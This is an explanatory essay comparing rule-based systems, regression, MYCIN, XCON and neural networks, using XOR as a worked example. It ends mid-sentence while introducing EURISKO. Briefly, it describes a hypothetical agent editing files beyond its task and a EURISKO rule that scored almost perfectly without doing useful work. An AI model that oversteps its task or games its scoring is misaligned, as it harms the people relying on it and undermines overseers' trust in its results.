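# Rule-based programs, statistical regression and expert systems compared with deep neural networks: where their abilities come from and why their outputs surprise

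## How rules, regression, expert systems and deep networks each produce an output

Rule-based programs, expert systems, statistical regression and deep neural networks all turn an input into an output, but the steps in between come from different sources. A rule-based program applies if-then rules that a person wrote. An expert system chains many such rules, taken from human specialists, until it reaches a conclusion. Statistical regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. A person chooses the inputs, and a fitting procedure estimates the weights from data. A deep neural network has many layers of simple units. Training sets the weights of all the layers together, so the middle layers come to compute quantities that no person specified.

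Regression is older than the electronic computer. Within artificial intelligence, rules and logic dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s, according to *Between the Booms*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*. In the 1980s people called almost any program that automated a complex process with encoded rules an expert system, and in the 1990s the industry renamed the same idea business logic. Much office software still works this way. Rules-based analytics, for example, sorts or flags data by fixed conditions that people wrote, such as a limit on the size of a bank transfer. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton explain that people design both the symbols and the rules of inference in the rule-based tradition, whereas in their own tradition people design only the procedure that adjusts a network's connections.

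That contrast leads to the common claim that older systems did only what people told them to do, whereas deep networks surprise their builders. This claim treats several separate ideas as one, and a very small task is enough to show how they differ.

### The exclusive-or task

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

A single hand-written rule solves the problem: IF x1 differs from x2 THEN answer 1, ELSE answer 0. The rule needs no data because the person who wrote it already knew how to work out the answer.

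An expert system separates the rules, which form its knowledge base, from the inference engine, a general program that applies them. Avigad (2025), in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, describes the design of such a system as encoding knowledge in rules and using them to draw inferences. For exclusive-or the knowledge base could hold three rules:

- IF x1 is 1 or x2 is 1, THEN conclude "at least one".
- IF x1 is 1 and x2 is 1, THEN conclude "both".
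- IF "at least one" holds and "both" does not, THEN answer 1, ELSE answer 0.

Given the inputs 1 and 1, the engine records "at least one" and "both", finds that the condition for answering 1 fails, and answers 0. The engine itself contains nothing about exclusive-or, so with other rules it could advise on infections, as the medical program MYCIN did. It can also print the rules it applied, which gives the user a reason for the answer.

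Linear regression starts from a fixed form and leaves the numbers open:

ŷ = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn

Here ŷ is the prediction, each x is a feature (a measurable property of the input), and each w is a weight. The constant b is called the intercept or bias. The weights and bias are the model's parameters. The least-squares method finds the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

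The method fails completely on exclusive-or. Whether x1 is 0 or 1, the two correct answers are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. So x1 alone carries no information about the answer, and neither does x2. Least squares therefore sets both weights to 0 and the intercept to 0.5, and the model always predicts 0.5. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a reader's notes on the textbook chapter of that name by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, gives the same result.

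Logistic regression is the usual variant for yes-or-no outcomes. It passes the weighted sum through a curve that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, so that the result can serve as a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) works through an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5 and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The weighted sum plus the bias, z, is 0.87, which the sigmoid function converts to an output of 0.70. The sigmoid does not help with exclusive-or, where the best fit is again an output of 0.5 for every input.

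More data would not help either. Suppose some choice of w1, w2 and b made the weighted sum positive exactly when the answer is 1. Then b cannot be positive, because the answer for (0,0) is 0. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) require w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, and adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Since b is not positive, w1 + w2 + b is also positive, so the model answers 1 for (1,1), where it should answer 0. On a plot of x1 against x2, no straight line separates the two groups of points. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published this kind of limit for single-layer networks in 1969.

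A person can rescue the regression by adding one feature, the product x1·x2, which equals 1 only when both inputs are 1. Least squares then finds the exact solution:

y = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2

The numbers 1, 1 and −2 came from the data, but a person had the idea of measuring a product. Most of the skill in applied regression used to lie in having such ideas.

A small neural network also solves the task, from x1 and x2 alone. Each unit in it computes a weighted sum plus a bias, exactly as a regression does, and then applies a simple bent function, here max(0, z), which replaces negative values with 0. Two units sit between input and output, in what is called a hidden layer:

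h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | Correct answer | Regression on x1, x2 | Regression with product | h1 | h2 | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network succeeds because its hidden layer moves (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point, as the h1 and h2 columns show, and a straight line can then separate the groups. On these four cases, h2 has the same values as the product feature. Without the bend, the network would compute a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum, so it would reduce to the regression that predicts 0.5.

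Jurafsky and Martin describe a network classifier as logistic regression on features that the earlier layers compute. Those features are the network's learned representation. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines "deep" as referring only to the number of layers. The network above has two layers, while modern networks often have dozens.

### How training finds the hidden features

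So far a person has chosen the network's nine parameters, so it is no less hand-made than the rule. In practice training sets them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made the standard procedure widely known in 1986. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Set all the weights to small random numbers.
2. Run one example forward through the layers and read off the output.
3. Subtract the output from the correct answer. This difference, multiplied by the slope of the output unit's function, is the output unit's error signal.
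4. Send the signals backward. A hidden unit adds up the signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and multiplies the total by the slope of its own function.
5. Change every weight by a small constant (the learning rate) times the signal at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end. Then take the next example.

Backpropagation, the backward pass, computes the gradient, which lists how fast the error would change if each weight changed. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the error.

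For example, if the weight from h2 to the output in the network above were −1 instead of −2, the inputs (1,1) would give h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, and the output would be 2 − 1 = 1. The correct answer is 0, so the error signal is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers h1's weight from 1 to 0.8 and h2's from −1 to −1.1. If nothing else changed, the output on this example would drop to 0.5.

The signal also travels further back. Unit h2 receives −1 times its connecting weight of −1, which is +1, so the weights that lead into h2 grow from 1 to 1.1. This makes h2, which helps to suppress the wrong answer, more active on these inputs. The step also worsens the output for the inputs (0,1), which is now less than 1. Later examples have to pull the weights back, and training continues through a very large number of these small trade-offs.

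To train a network by backpropagation, people supply examples, a measure of error and the layout of the network, but they don't specify features such as "both inputs are 1". In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams point out that a network without hidden units could solve exclusive-or if it were given a third input equal to 1 whenever both original inputs are 1. Their procedure was meant to make supplying such features unnecessary, and it later did so on a large scale for photographs and text.

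With hidden units, training is no longer guaranteed to reach the lowest possible error. Rumelhart and colleagues explain that without them, the error surface for linear units is shaped like a bowl, so small downhill steps reach the bottom. Hidden units add hollows in which training can get stuck. The researchers' simulations made them optimistic that this would seldom matter. They also reported surprise at the representations that the procedure found, so even its inventors had not foreseen the features, though the networks were small enough to draw on a page.

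Different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. The same chapter shows an exclusive-or network with direct connections from the inputs to the output and a single hidden unit that switches on only when both inputs are on. The training examples do not determine which arrangement the network will learn, and *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that real training need not produce such clean numbers.

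Unlike most tasks, exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so a builder can check them all. Nobody can check every possible photograph or loan application. For those tasks, generalisation matters most, meaning performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Much of what surprises builders occurs on those inputs.

### Output space

How far a system can surprise anyone also depends on what it is able to put out at all. The output space of a system is the set of all the outputs it is able to give. Some typical cases:

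- A rule that checks a bank transfer: "flag" or "do not flag".
- A linear regression that predicts a house price: any number, including a negative one.
- A classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories: one of 1,000 labels, usually with a probability for each.
- A language model, which is a network trained to predict the next piece of text: any text up to its maximum length.

Bengio and colleagues note that a label for one of N categories carries at most log2(N) bits of information, or about 10 bits for 1,000 categories. A language model also picks from a fixed list, but it does so repeatedly. At each step, it gives every candidate i a score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). With a list of 50,000 pieces of text, a passage of only 20 pieces has 50,000^20 possible forms, or roughly 10^94. The model's builders cannot check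 them all in advance, whereas the programmer who wrote the bank rule knew both of its possible outputs before anyone used it.

A system with a narrow output space can still surprise people, but only in a limited range of ways. The bank rule may flag the wrong transfer. A formula with only three weights can give bad results on inputs outside the cases it fits. For example, the product regression above returns 3 + 3 − 18 = −12 for the inputs 3 and 3.

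### Lovelace and Turing on surprise

The argument about whether machines can surprise their makers predates working computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. To prevent exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and could follow an analysis but not anticipate a new truth.

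Her claim is that the procedure comes from a person, who may well find the result new, although people often quote this remark as a denial that machines can produce anything unforeseen. Elsewhere in her notes she stresses that the engine can solve a formula nobody has worked out before, provided that someone knows the series of operations. She expected it to deliver values that people could hardly reach by hand. She also mentions feeding it arbitrary laws to obtain numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of, though she doubted that this would be very useful.

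In 1950, Alan Turing responded to the objection that a machine can never take people by surprise. He wrote, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," though he admitted that this was largely because he calculated carelessly or not at all. He thought the objection relied on the false assumption that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. He also described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. A person had written every instruction in it, yet Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number.

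Turing expected his critic to reply that the surprise came from a creative act by the observer, so the machine deserved no credit for it. He did not pursue this objection because it led back to the question of consciousness. The objection matters little when comparing systems, because whether a builder foresaw an output is a fact about the builder that can often be established from records.

On this reading, the two positions are compatible because Lovelace was writing about who supplies the method and Turing about who works out its consequences. Learning complicates Lovelace's position. Turing proposed writing a simple program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. People know how to order a network's training, but they do not order h2, or whatever takes its place in a network with billions of weights.

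### Four kinds of unexpected output

An unexpected output is one that the builders did not foresee. Such outputs otherwise have little in common, and four kinds need to be discussed separately.

An unexpected output may be a good solution, as when a network trained on exclusive-or settles on one hidden unit although its builder expected two. It may be an error, like the −12 above. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a part breaks, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine works as designed but produces a false result. The −12 is an error of conclusion. An unexpected output may also reveal an ability that nobody aimed for, as when people train a model to predict text and find that it can translate. Or it may be an action outside the task. An agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools over many steps, might be told to repair one file and then alter several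 others. This can happen only when a system's possible outputs include actions, so a regression that prints a number cannot alter a file.

An unexpected output may still be explainable afterwards. A program with a thousand rules can easily reach a conclusion that none of its programmers expected, but a printout of the rules it applied will show how it got there. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, treats such programs as fully predictable because each step can be traced. That is true for anyone who carries out every step, but Turing's point was that people mostly do not.

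Conversely, the builders of a network that recognises cats may expect the correct label on the next photograph, because the network was right 95 times in 100 in tests, but be unable to say how the weights produce that label. Avigad writes of concepts spread opaquely over billions of parameters. *Between the Booms* describes a similar problem in earlier statistical language systems, whose weights had no documented link to particular pieces of knowledge.

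A trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, as Havlík notes, so it gives the same output for the same input. Outputs vary mostly because language-model software is usually designed to draw the next piece of text at random, according to the probabilities the network computes. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable text. Hardware adds a little more variation, because computers round decimals and the rounding can depend on the order in which parallel processors finish their sums.

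Training also has random elements, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as redrawing all of them. This randomness affects which network training produces. Once the weights are fixed and sampling is off, an odd answer that appears every time someone repeats the question has a cause inside the network.

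## MYCIN and XCON: expert knowledge written as rules

MYCIN and XCON were expert systems, with no trained weights and no random element. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for severe infections, but it never went into routine use. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON regularly from January 1980 to work out how to assemble computers from the parts that customers had ordered. Each system did one narrow job about as well as human specialists. XCON's surprising outputs are better documented because it handled real orders for years, while MYCIN worked mostly on test cases.

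### How MYCIN reached its advice

A doctor often has to treat a severe infection before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN's task was to work out which organisms were likely, given what the doctor already knew, and to choose drugs that would act against them. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes a program of 200 rules, and by 1978 the number had grown to almost 500. One of the rules runs as follows, in paraphrase:

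- IF the organism is Gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it is aerobic, THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

The Gram stain is a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups. Aerobic bacteria grow in the presence of oxygen, and the Enterobacteriaceae are the family that includes *E. coli*. The specialist who supplied the rule also supplied the 0.8, which represents how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

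MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which means starting from the conclusion and working back to the facts it depends on. Every consultation began with the same goal rule, number 92. In short, if some organism requires treatment, and the program has also considered organisms that no culture has shown, then it should list the possible drugs and choose the best. Otherwise it should report that the patient needs no treatment. The chain then grew like this:

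1. Rule 92 depends on whether any organism requires treatment. The program has no value for this, so it looks up the rules that can supply one. Rule 90 is among them: organisms associated with significant disease require treatment.
2. The record of the patient is still empty, so the program asks the doctor whether the laboratory has found any organisms.
3. For each organism, rule 90 depends on whether it is significant or merely a contaminant. Five rules bear on that. According to rule 38, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant.
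4. Rule 38 depends on where the sample came from. No rule can work that out, so the program asks the doctor.
5. The doctor types "blood", which is normally sterile. Rule 38 now applies, then rule 90, and the first condition of rule 92 holds.

This sequence of questions followed from which rules mentioned which facts, not from a script that someone had written, so two patients could get quite different consultations from the same rules. When programmers added a rule, the program filed it under the fact it could establish, and every later consultation that needed that fact would use it. The programmers therefore did not have to specify how the new rule connected with the old ones.

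For laboratory results, MYCIN asked the doctor first and used its rules only if the doctor did not know. For judgements, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried its rules first. The doctor could answer "unknown" to any question, and MYCIN then ignored the rules that needed the missing fact.

### Certainty factors

The 0.8 in the rule above is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1. A factor of +1 means that a statement is definitely true, −1 that it is definitely false, and 0 that there is no evidence or that the evidence balances out. Doctors could attach factors to their own answers, as whole numbers from −10 to 10. Shortliffe explains that whole numbers were easier to type and discouraged people from comparing them with probabilities.

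If the record gives "Gram-negative" a factor of 1.0, "rod-shaped" 0.8 and "aerobic" 0.6, the program takes the smallest, 0.6, as the confidence in the conditions as a whole. It multiplies this by the rule's own factor, 0.8, and gets 0.48 for the Enterobacteriaceae. Conditions like these count as met only if their factors are above 0.2, a threshold the developers found by trial.

Often several rules support the same conclusion. If two of them give positive factors a and b, the program combines them as follows:

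combined factor = a + b(1 − a)

Certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.4 combine to give 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The new evidence removes 40 per cent of the doubt left by the earlier evidence. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1.

The objection to this scheme is that the factors look like probabilities without behaving consistently as probabilities. Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan had originally defined a positive factor as the share of the doubt that the evidence removes:

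CF = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

Here P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) is its probability afterwards. In 1976 J. Barclay Adams pointed out that a less probable hypothesis can get a higher factor than a more probable one, because the factor measures how much the evidence raised the probability rather than the final probability. If the evidence raises one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and another from 0.2 to 0.8, their factors are 0.5 and 0.75.

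The combining formula has a related weakness. It agrees with the definition if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both among patients in general and among patients without the disease, but symptoms of a single illness rarely meet that condition. If two rules of strength 0.6 both respond to the same finding, the formula gives 0.84, although the second rule adds no evidence. Rule writers could prevent this by putting related findings into a single rule, but they had to notice the relation first. The scheme was still practical, because specialists could say that some evidence was "strongly suggestive" but could not supply the figures that a proper calculation would have required on how often hundreds of findings occur together.

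### WHY and HOW

When the program asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. If the question was where the sample came from, the program displayed rule 38 in English and explained that it needed the site to decide whether the organism was significant. Typing WHY again displayed rule 90, which needed that conclusion, and typing it once more displayed rule 92, which needed the conclusion of rule 90. The doctor could also type HOW to find out how the program had concluded that an organism was significant. The program then listed the rules that supported the conclusion, and the doctor could ask HOW again about each of their conditions.

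The program assembled its English explanations from stored phrases, one for each fact and function that a rule could mention. The wording was stiff, but the explanations accurately recorded which rules had run. Explanations written by a language model may not accurately describe how it produced its output.

MYCIN stored rules without the medical reasons behind them. William Clancey, who had worked on the program, gave a well-known example in 1983. One rule advised against giving tetracycline to young children. The drug discolours growing teeth, but the program contained nothing about teeth, so a doctor who asked for the reason was shown only the rule.

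### The 1979 evaluation

In an earlier study, the specialists who assessed MYCIN's advice on blood infections knew which advice came from the program, and they often disagreed with one another about the right treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore ran a blinded test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know the program's rules on meningitis picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis.

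Each case had ten prescriptions. One was the treatment the patient had actually received. The others came from MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, all working from the same written summary. The human prescribers could consult any books and had no time limit. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator thought it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative.

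| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
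| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings out of 80 separated it from the best specialist. A statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but they included a student who scored 30 per cent, so the test is little help in deciding who was best. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. The study had to stay small because each evaluator had 100 prescriptions to judge. The results support the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists for this disease, but they are not enough to show that it did better.

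A score of 65 per cent also looks worse than it was, because the evaluators disagreed with each other. MYCIN's recommendation did not get majority approval in three cases, and each time it had recommended penicillin alone. In one of these, four evaluators had chosen the same treatment and the other four wanted a second drug as well. In the other two, most evaluators preferred a pair of drugs. The doctors who had treated the patients prescribed the most drugs. They gave two or three in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

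Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's success to the detail of its rules and to its thoroughness. It checked for every disease in its rules every time, including rare ones a doctor might not think of. In one case, headache and other neurological symptoms lasting a week were a subtle clue to tuberculosis. But people had also done part of the work before the program started, by examining the patients, reading the charts and deciding which facts belonged in the summary.

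### A closed vocabulary and its gaps

MYCIN could rarely surprise a specialist, because it could only select from lists that people had written. It could identify about 120 organisms. Up to six of them can be combined in about 3.9 billion ways, so nobody had examined more than a tiny fraction of the possible diagnoses. But specialists already knew every organism and drug in them. MYCIN could not name an organism missing from its list or suggest a treatment that no specialist had mentioned.

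The input was just as restricted. In 1975 the program used 65 clinical parameters, such as the patient's allergies or the shape of an organism, and most accepted only a number, a yes or no, or an item from a list. If a doctor typed something else, the program tried its dictionary of synonyms and then a spelling correction. If both failed, it displayed some sample answers and repeated the question. Shortliffe avoided questions that invited free answers that would have been hard to interpret. For example, the program asked whether there was evidence of meningitis, and accepted yes or no, instead of asking for the diagnosis.

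This made the program predictable but left gaps. Shortliffe called it a "dubious assumption" that the parameters covered everything of clinical importance. If a fact had no parameter, the doctor had nowhere to enter it and no rule could refer to it, so the program would give the same advice as if the fact did not exist.

Rules could also interact in ways that were hard to see from reading any one of them. Suppose a rule gives an organism a certainty factor of 0.15. This is below the threshold of 0.2, so rules that require the organism stay inactive. If a specialist then adds another rule worth 0.15, intending it only as weak evidence, the combined factor is 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.28. This is above the threshold, so rules elsewhere in the program begin to apply.

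The best-known example of a gap in MYCIN's knowledge comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he wrote that if a user told MYCIN a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died by then. Cholera kills through fluid loss, often within days, and the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid. McCarthy added that a doctor would presumably know this.

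The criticism is a little unfair, because Stanford had built MYCIN for blood infections and meningitis, not cholera. But the program could not detect when a case was outside the area its rules covered. Those rules connected organisms with drugs, and none of them represented an illness that gets worse from hour to hour. People call such programs brittle because the quality of their output drops abruptly at the edge of the area the rules cover, and nothing in the output shows the drop. Even the HOW command would have displayed a flawless chain of rules leading to the tetracycline.

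MYCIN was never used on hospital wards, for reasons other than its accuracy. Yu and colleagues listed four unanswered questions: whether practising doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what the legal consequences would be. The program also ran on a large research computer shared by many people. Doctors had to type in facts that the hospital already held on paper, and a consultation could easily take half an hour. No one had settled who would be responsible if the program's advice harmed a patient.

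### XCON: one step at a time

Digital gave customers so much choice of components that most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. For each order, somebody had to check that no parts were missing and that they would all work together, then draw diagrams for the technicians who assembled them. The company had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program for this. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University started working on the problem for one model, the VAX-11/780. He called his program R1, and the production version became known as XCON.

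McDermott (1980), in *R1*, counted about 420 components with roughly eight relevant properties each, such as voltage or size, which makes more than 3,300 facts. A database held these facts, and the rules held the constraints on how the components could go together.

MYCIN started from a goal and worked back to the facts. XCON worked by forward chaining, which starts from the facts and adds to them until nothing more follows. The facts of the order sat in a working memory, and the rule interpreter repeated a short cycle:

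1. Find every rule whose conditions match the contents of the working memory.
2. Choose one of these rules.
3. Carry out its action, which changes the working memory.

One of the rules deals with disk drives and the massbus, a channel that connects disk and tape drives to the processor. A single-port drive connects to one massbus and a dual-port drive to two. In paraphrase:

- IF the current subtask is to distribute drives among the massbuses,
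- and a single-port disk drive has no massbus yet,
- and no dual-port disk drive is still waiting,
- and the number of devices that each massbus should carry is in the working memory,
- and some massbus has at least one disk drive and should take more,
- and the type of cable that would link the drive to the previous device is in the working memory,
- THEN assign the drive to that massbus.

An invented order has four single-port drives and two massbuses, each of which should carry two drives. Drives A and B are already in place, one on each massbus, and the cable types are known. The rule matches in four ways, because C or D could go on either massbus. The interpreter picks one, say C on the first massbus, and the rule's action records the assignment. That massbus is now full, so on the next cycle the rule matches in only one way, with D on the second massbus. After that, it no longer matches.

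At this point only the subtask's closing rule applies. Its only condition is that this subtask is the current one, so it has matched all along. It did not run earlier because the interpreter runs a more specific rule first, meaning one that matches all the facts another rule does and some others too. The closing rule now ends the subtask, and the program moves on.

A typical order took about 1,000 such steps, with an average of three possible continuations at each. At around 150 milliseconds a step, that came to two and a half minutes. The program rarely had to undo anything, because its rules contained enough knowledge to make each step correct when it was taken. The exception was fitting circuit boards into a limited space, where XCON tried the best sequence first, then less ideal ones, and added another box to the order if none fitted.

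The lack of backtracking surprised McDermott. He had assumed that the program would have to propose arrangements, test them and discard the bad ones, and he had written rules for the testing. In *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of the project, he reports that the testing rules turned out to be unnecessary. His group removed about 100 of them when it rewrote the program.

### Accuracy and savings

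Published figures for XCON's accuracy vary widely, partly because they come from different years and partly because people counted different things as errors.

In October and November 1979, six experts at Digital checked the program's output for the 50 most recent orders. They found 12 mistakes. If each mistake was in a different order, 76 per cent of the orders were correct, just above the 75 per cent that McDermott had promised. But ten of the mistakes concerned details that human configurers never worked out, so by the standard applied to people, the program made two mistakes in 50 orders. McDermott's group also corrected the errors after every ten orders, so a slightly better program handled the later batches.

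Between May and December 1980, when the program was in regular use, staff at the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of the orders. McDermott writes that the problems fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the input, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Only the first three were faults in the program. If each report concerned one problem, about 24 per cent of the orders had such a fault, almost the same rate as in the 1979 test. Many people at Digital were still disappointed, because they had expected the program to be right at least 90 per cent of the time by then.

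Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives XCON's accuracy in 1986 as 95 to 98 per cent over 80,000 orders, and its savings as $25 million a year. These figures are secondhand, and the savings are an estimate. The accuracy is plausible after six more years of corrections. It is also close to what the 1979 test would have shown if the experts had counted only the two mistakes that mattered by human standards.

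### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

McDermott wrote the first version of XCON in about three months. Most of the work after that was finding out what the experts knew. People who built expert systems called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, because getting the rules from specialists took much longer than writing the program that applied them.

The experts at Digital could readily describe the main stages of the job and their order. They also knew many details about particular combinations of parts, but these came to mind only when they saw a wrong diagram. So McDermott ran the program on real orders, showed the experts the output and asked what was wrong. A single mistake often led to several new rules, because discussing it reminded the expert of related situations. For two of the subtasks, the experts swore that they had told him everything, so he wrote those parts as fixed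 procedures. It later turned out that they had left things out.

This made it hard to judge how far along the program was. In April 1979 McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed, but by September the number of rules had tripled. The first 250 rules could configure simple orders correctly, and it took another 500 to handle special situations.

| Date | Rules | Stage | Source |
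|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Ready for testing | McDermott |
| April 1980 | 772 | In use at Digital | McDermott |
| June 1980 | about 500 | After a rewrite in a newer rule language | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | In use at all of Digital's US assembly plants | McDermott |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Replacement under way | Soloway and colleagues |

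The last row comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), which also reports that about half of the rules changed every year. The drop in June 1980 shows that the number of rules is a poor measure of what a program can do. The new version had a third fewer rules but could do slightly more, because the rewrite removed duplicates and replaced groups of narrow rules with general ones. McDermott had not expected the program to shrink so much.

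McDermott's group and Digital added 350 rules to XCON in the second half of 1980, but only about 100 of them filled gaps that the problem reports had revealed. The rest met new requirements, one of which shocked McDermott. About 20 per cent of orders arrived incomplete, and XCON added the missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that it was adding them. When an order was incomplete, his plant assembled what it could and contacted the customer about the rest, so a diagram with extra parts was no use for assembly. The program had followed its rules correctly, but nobody had told McDermott how the plant worked. His group changed the program to configure such orders a second time without the parts that could not yet be connected.

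No rule could have detected this misunderstanding, because the rules described computers and not the usual practices of an assembly plant. The program also could not learn from the manager's complaint or from any of the problem reports. EURISKO, a program from the same period, wrote rules of its own, but MYCIN and XCON did not. A person had to understand each problem and write the correction.

### Rule interactions and the rewrite in RIME

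At first, the method's great strength seemed to be that rules were easy to add. Each rule states when it applies, so a programmer can add one without finding the right place for it in a long procedure. Programmers added support for incomplete orders and customers' special requirements to XCON with hardly any changes to the existing rules. McDermott counted this in favour of rule-based languages, but he also saw that a program that grows piece by piece becomes convoluted, and he expected XCON to need more than one rewrite.

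Members of the Stanford group are more pessimistic in their chapter *Knowledge Engineering*. They warn that when the programmer and the specialist are different people, it is almost impossible to keep a program's expertise consistent if it grows large through small additions.

The difficulty comes from the same feature that makes rules easy to add. Rules don't refer to each other and interact only through the working memory, so a rule's text doesn't show which other rules depend on it. Suppose Digital introduces a new disk drive that needs its own cabinet, and a maintainer writes a special rule for it. The new rule has all the conditions of the old disk rule and one more, so the interpreter selects it over the old one, as the maintainer intended. But the old rule also recorded that the drive was on a massbus, and the new one records only the cabinet. A cabling rule that requires a drive on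 a massbus therefore never runs, and the computer arrives without a cable, although the cabling rule is correct and unchanged.

One person may remember which of 250 rules look for what, but nobody knows all of a program with 6,200 rules when half of them change every year and several people are altering it at once. Digital had to keep changing the rules because it kept introducing new products. Wright (1993) cites a company estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the product knowledge changed each year, and calls the effort of keeping the rules up to date, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of the approach. By the end of 1980 Digital already had a group of 12 people for the program, and new maintainers needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language.

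Soloway and colleagues reported in 1987 that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change. Digital therefore developed a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit", and began to write a successor in it. In the old program, the order of steps often depended on which rule had the most specific conditions, and maintainers had to work that out from the rules themselves. RIME required developers to state each rule's role in solving the problem, so that the next person could look it up.

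## EURISKO: a rule-based program that surprised its author

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived EURISKO in 1976. Unlike XCON, it could write new rules and change old ones, but it had no neural network. Even so, it designed war-game fleets that Lenat had not thought of, and one of its rules earned a nearly perfect score without doing any useful work.

### AM, the program before EURISKO

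EURISKO grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. In *AM*, Lenat (1976) treats mathematical discovery as heuristic search. The program explores a huge number of possibilities, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose where to look next. Unlike MYCIN's rules, which were used to draw conclusions about a patient, a heuristic only indicates what may be worth trying.

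AM started with about 100 incomplete concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets, and about 250 heuristics. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in one hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also conjectured the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorisation into primes, though it could not prove its conjectures.

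Each concept in AM was defined by a small LISP program. The definition of "set of sets", for example, accepted an object if it was a set and all its elements were sets. AM could replace "set" with "list" throughout and get a test for lists of lists. It then treated the new test as the definition of a concept, created a record for that concept and later searched for examples of it.

This worked well while the definitions were a couple of lines long. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew to half a page, and small changes to them rarely produced anything useful. Lenat concluded that the program needed new heuristics for the new areas it had reached, and he designed EURISKO to find them.

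### Units, slots and one cycle of work

EURISKO stored its knowledge in units, also called frames, which are records with named slots. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, his main account of the program, published in 1983, prints the unit for a weapon called the energy gun. Some of its slots were:

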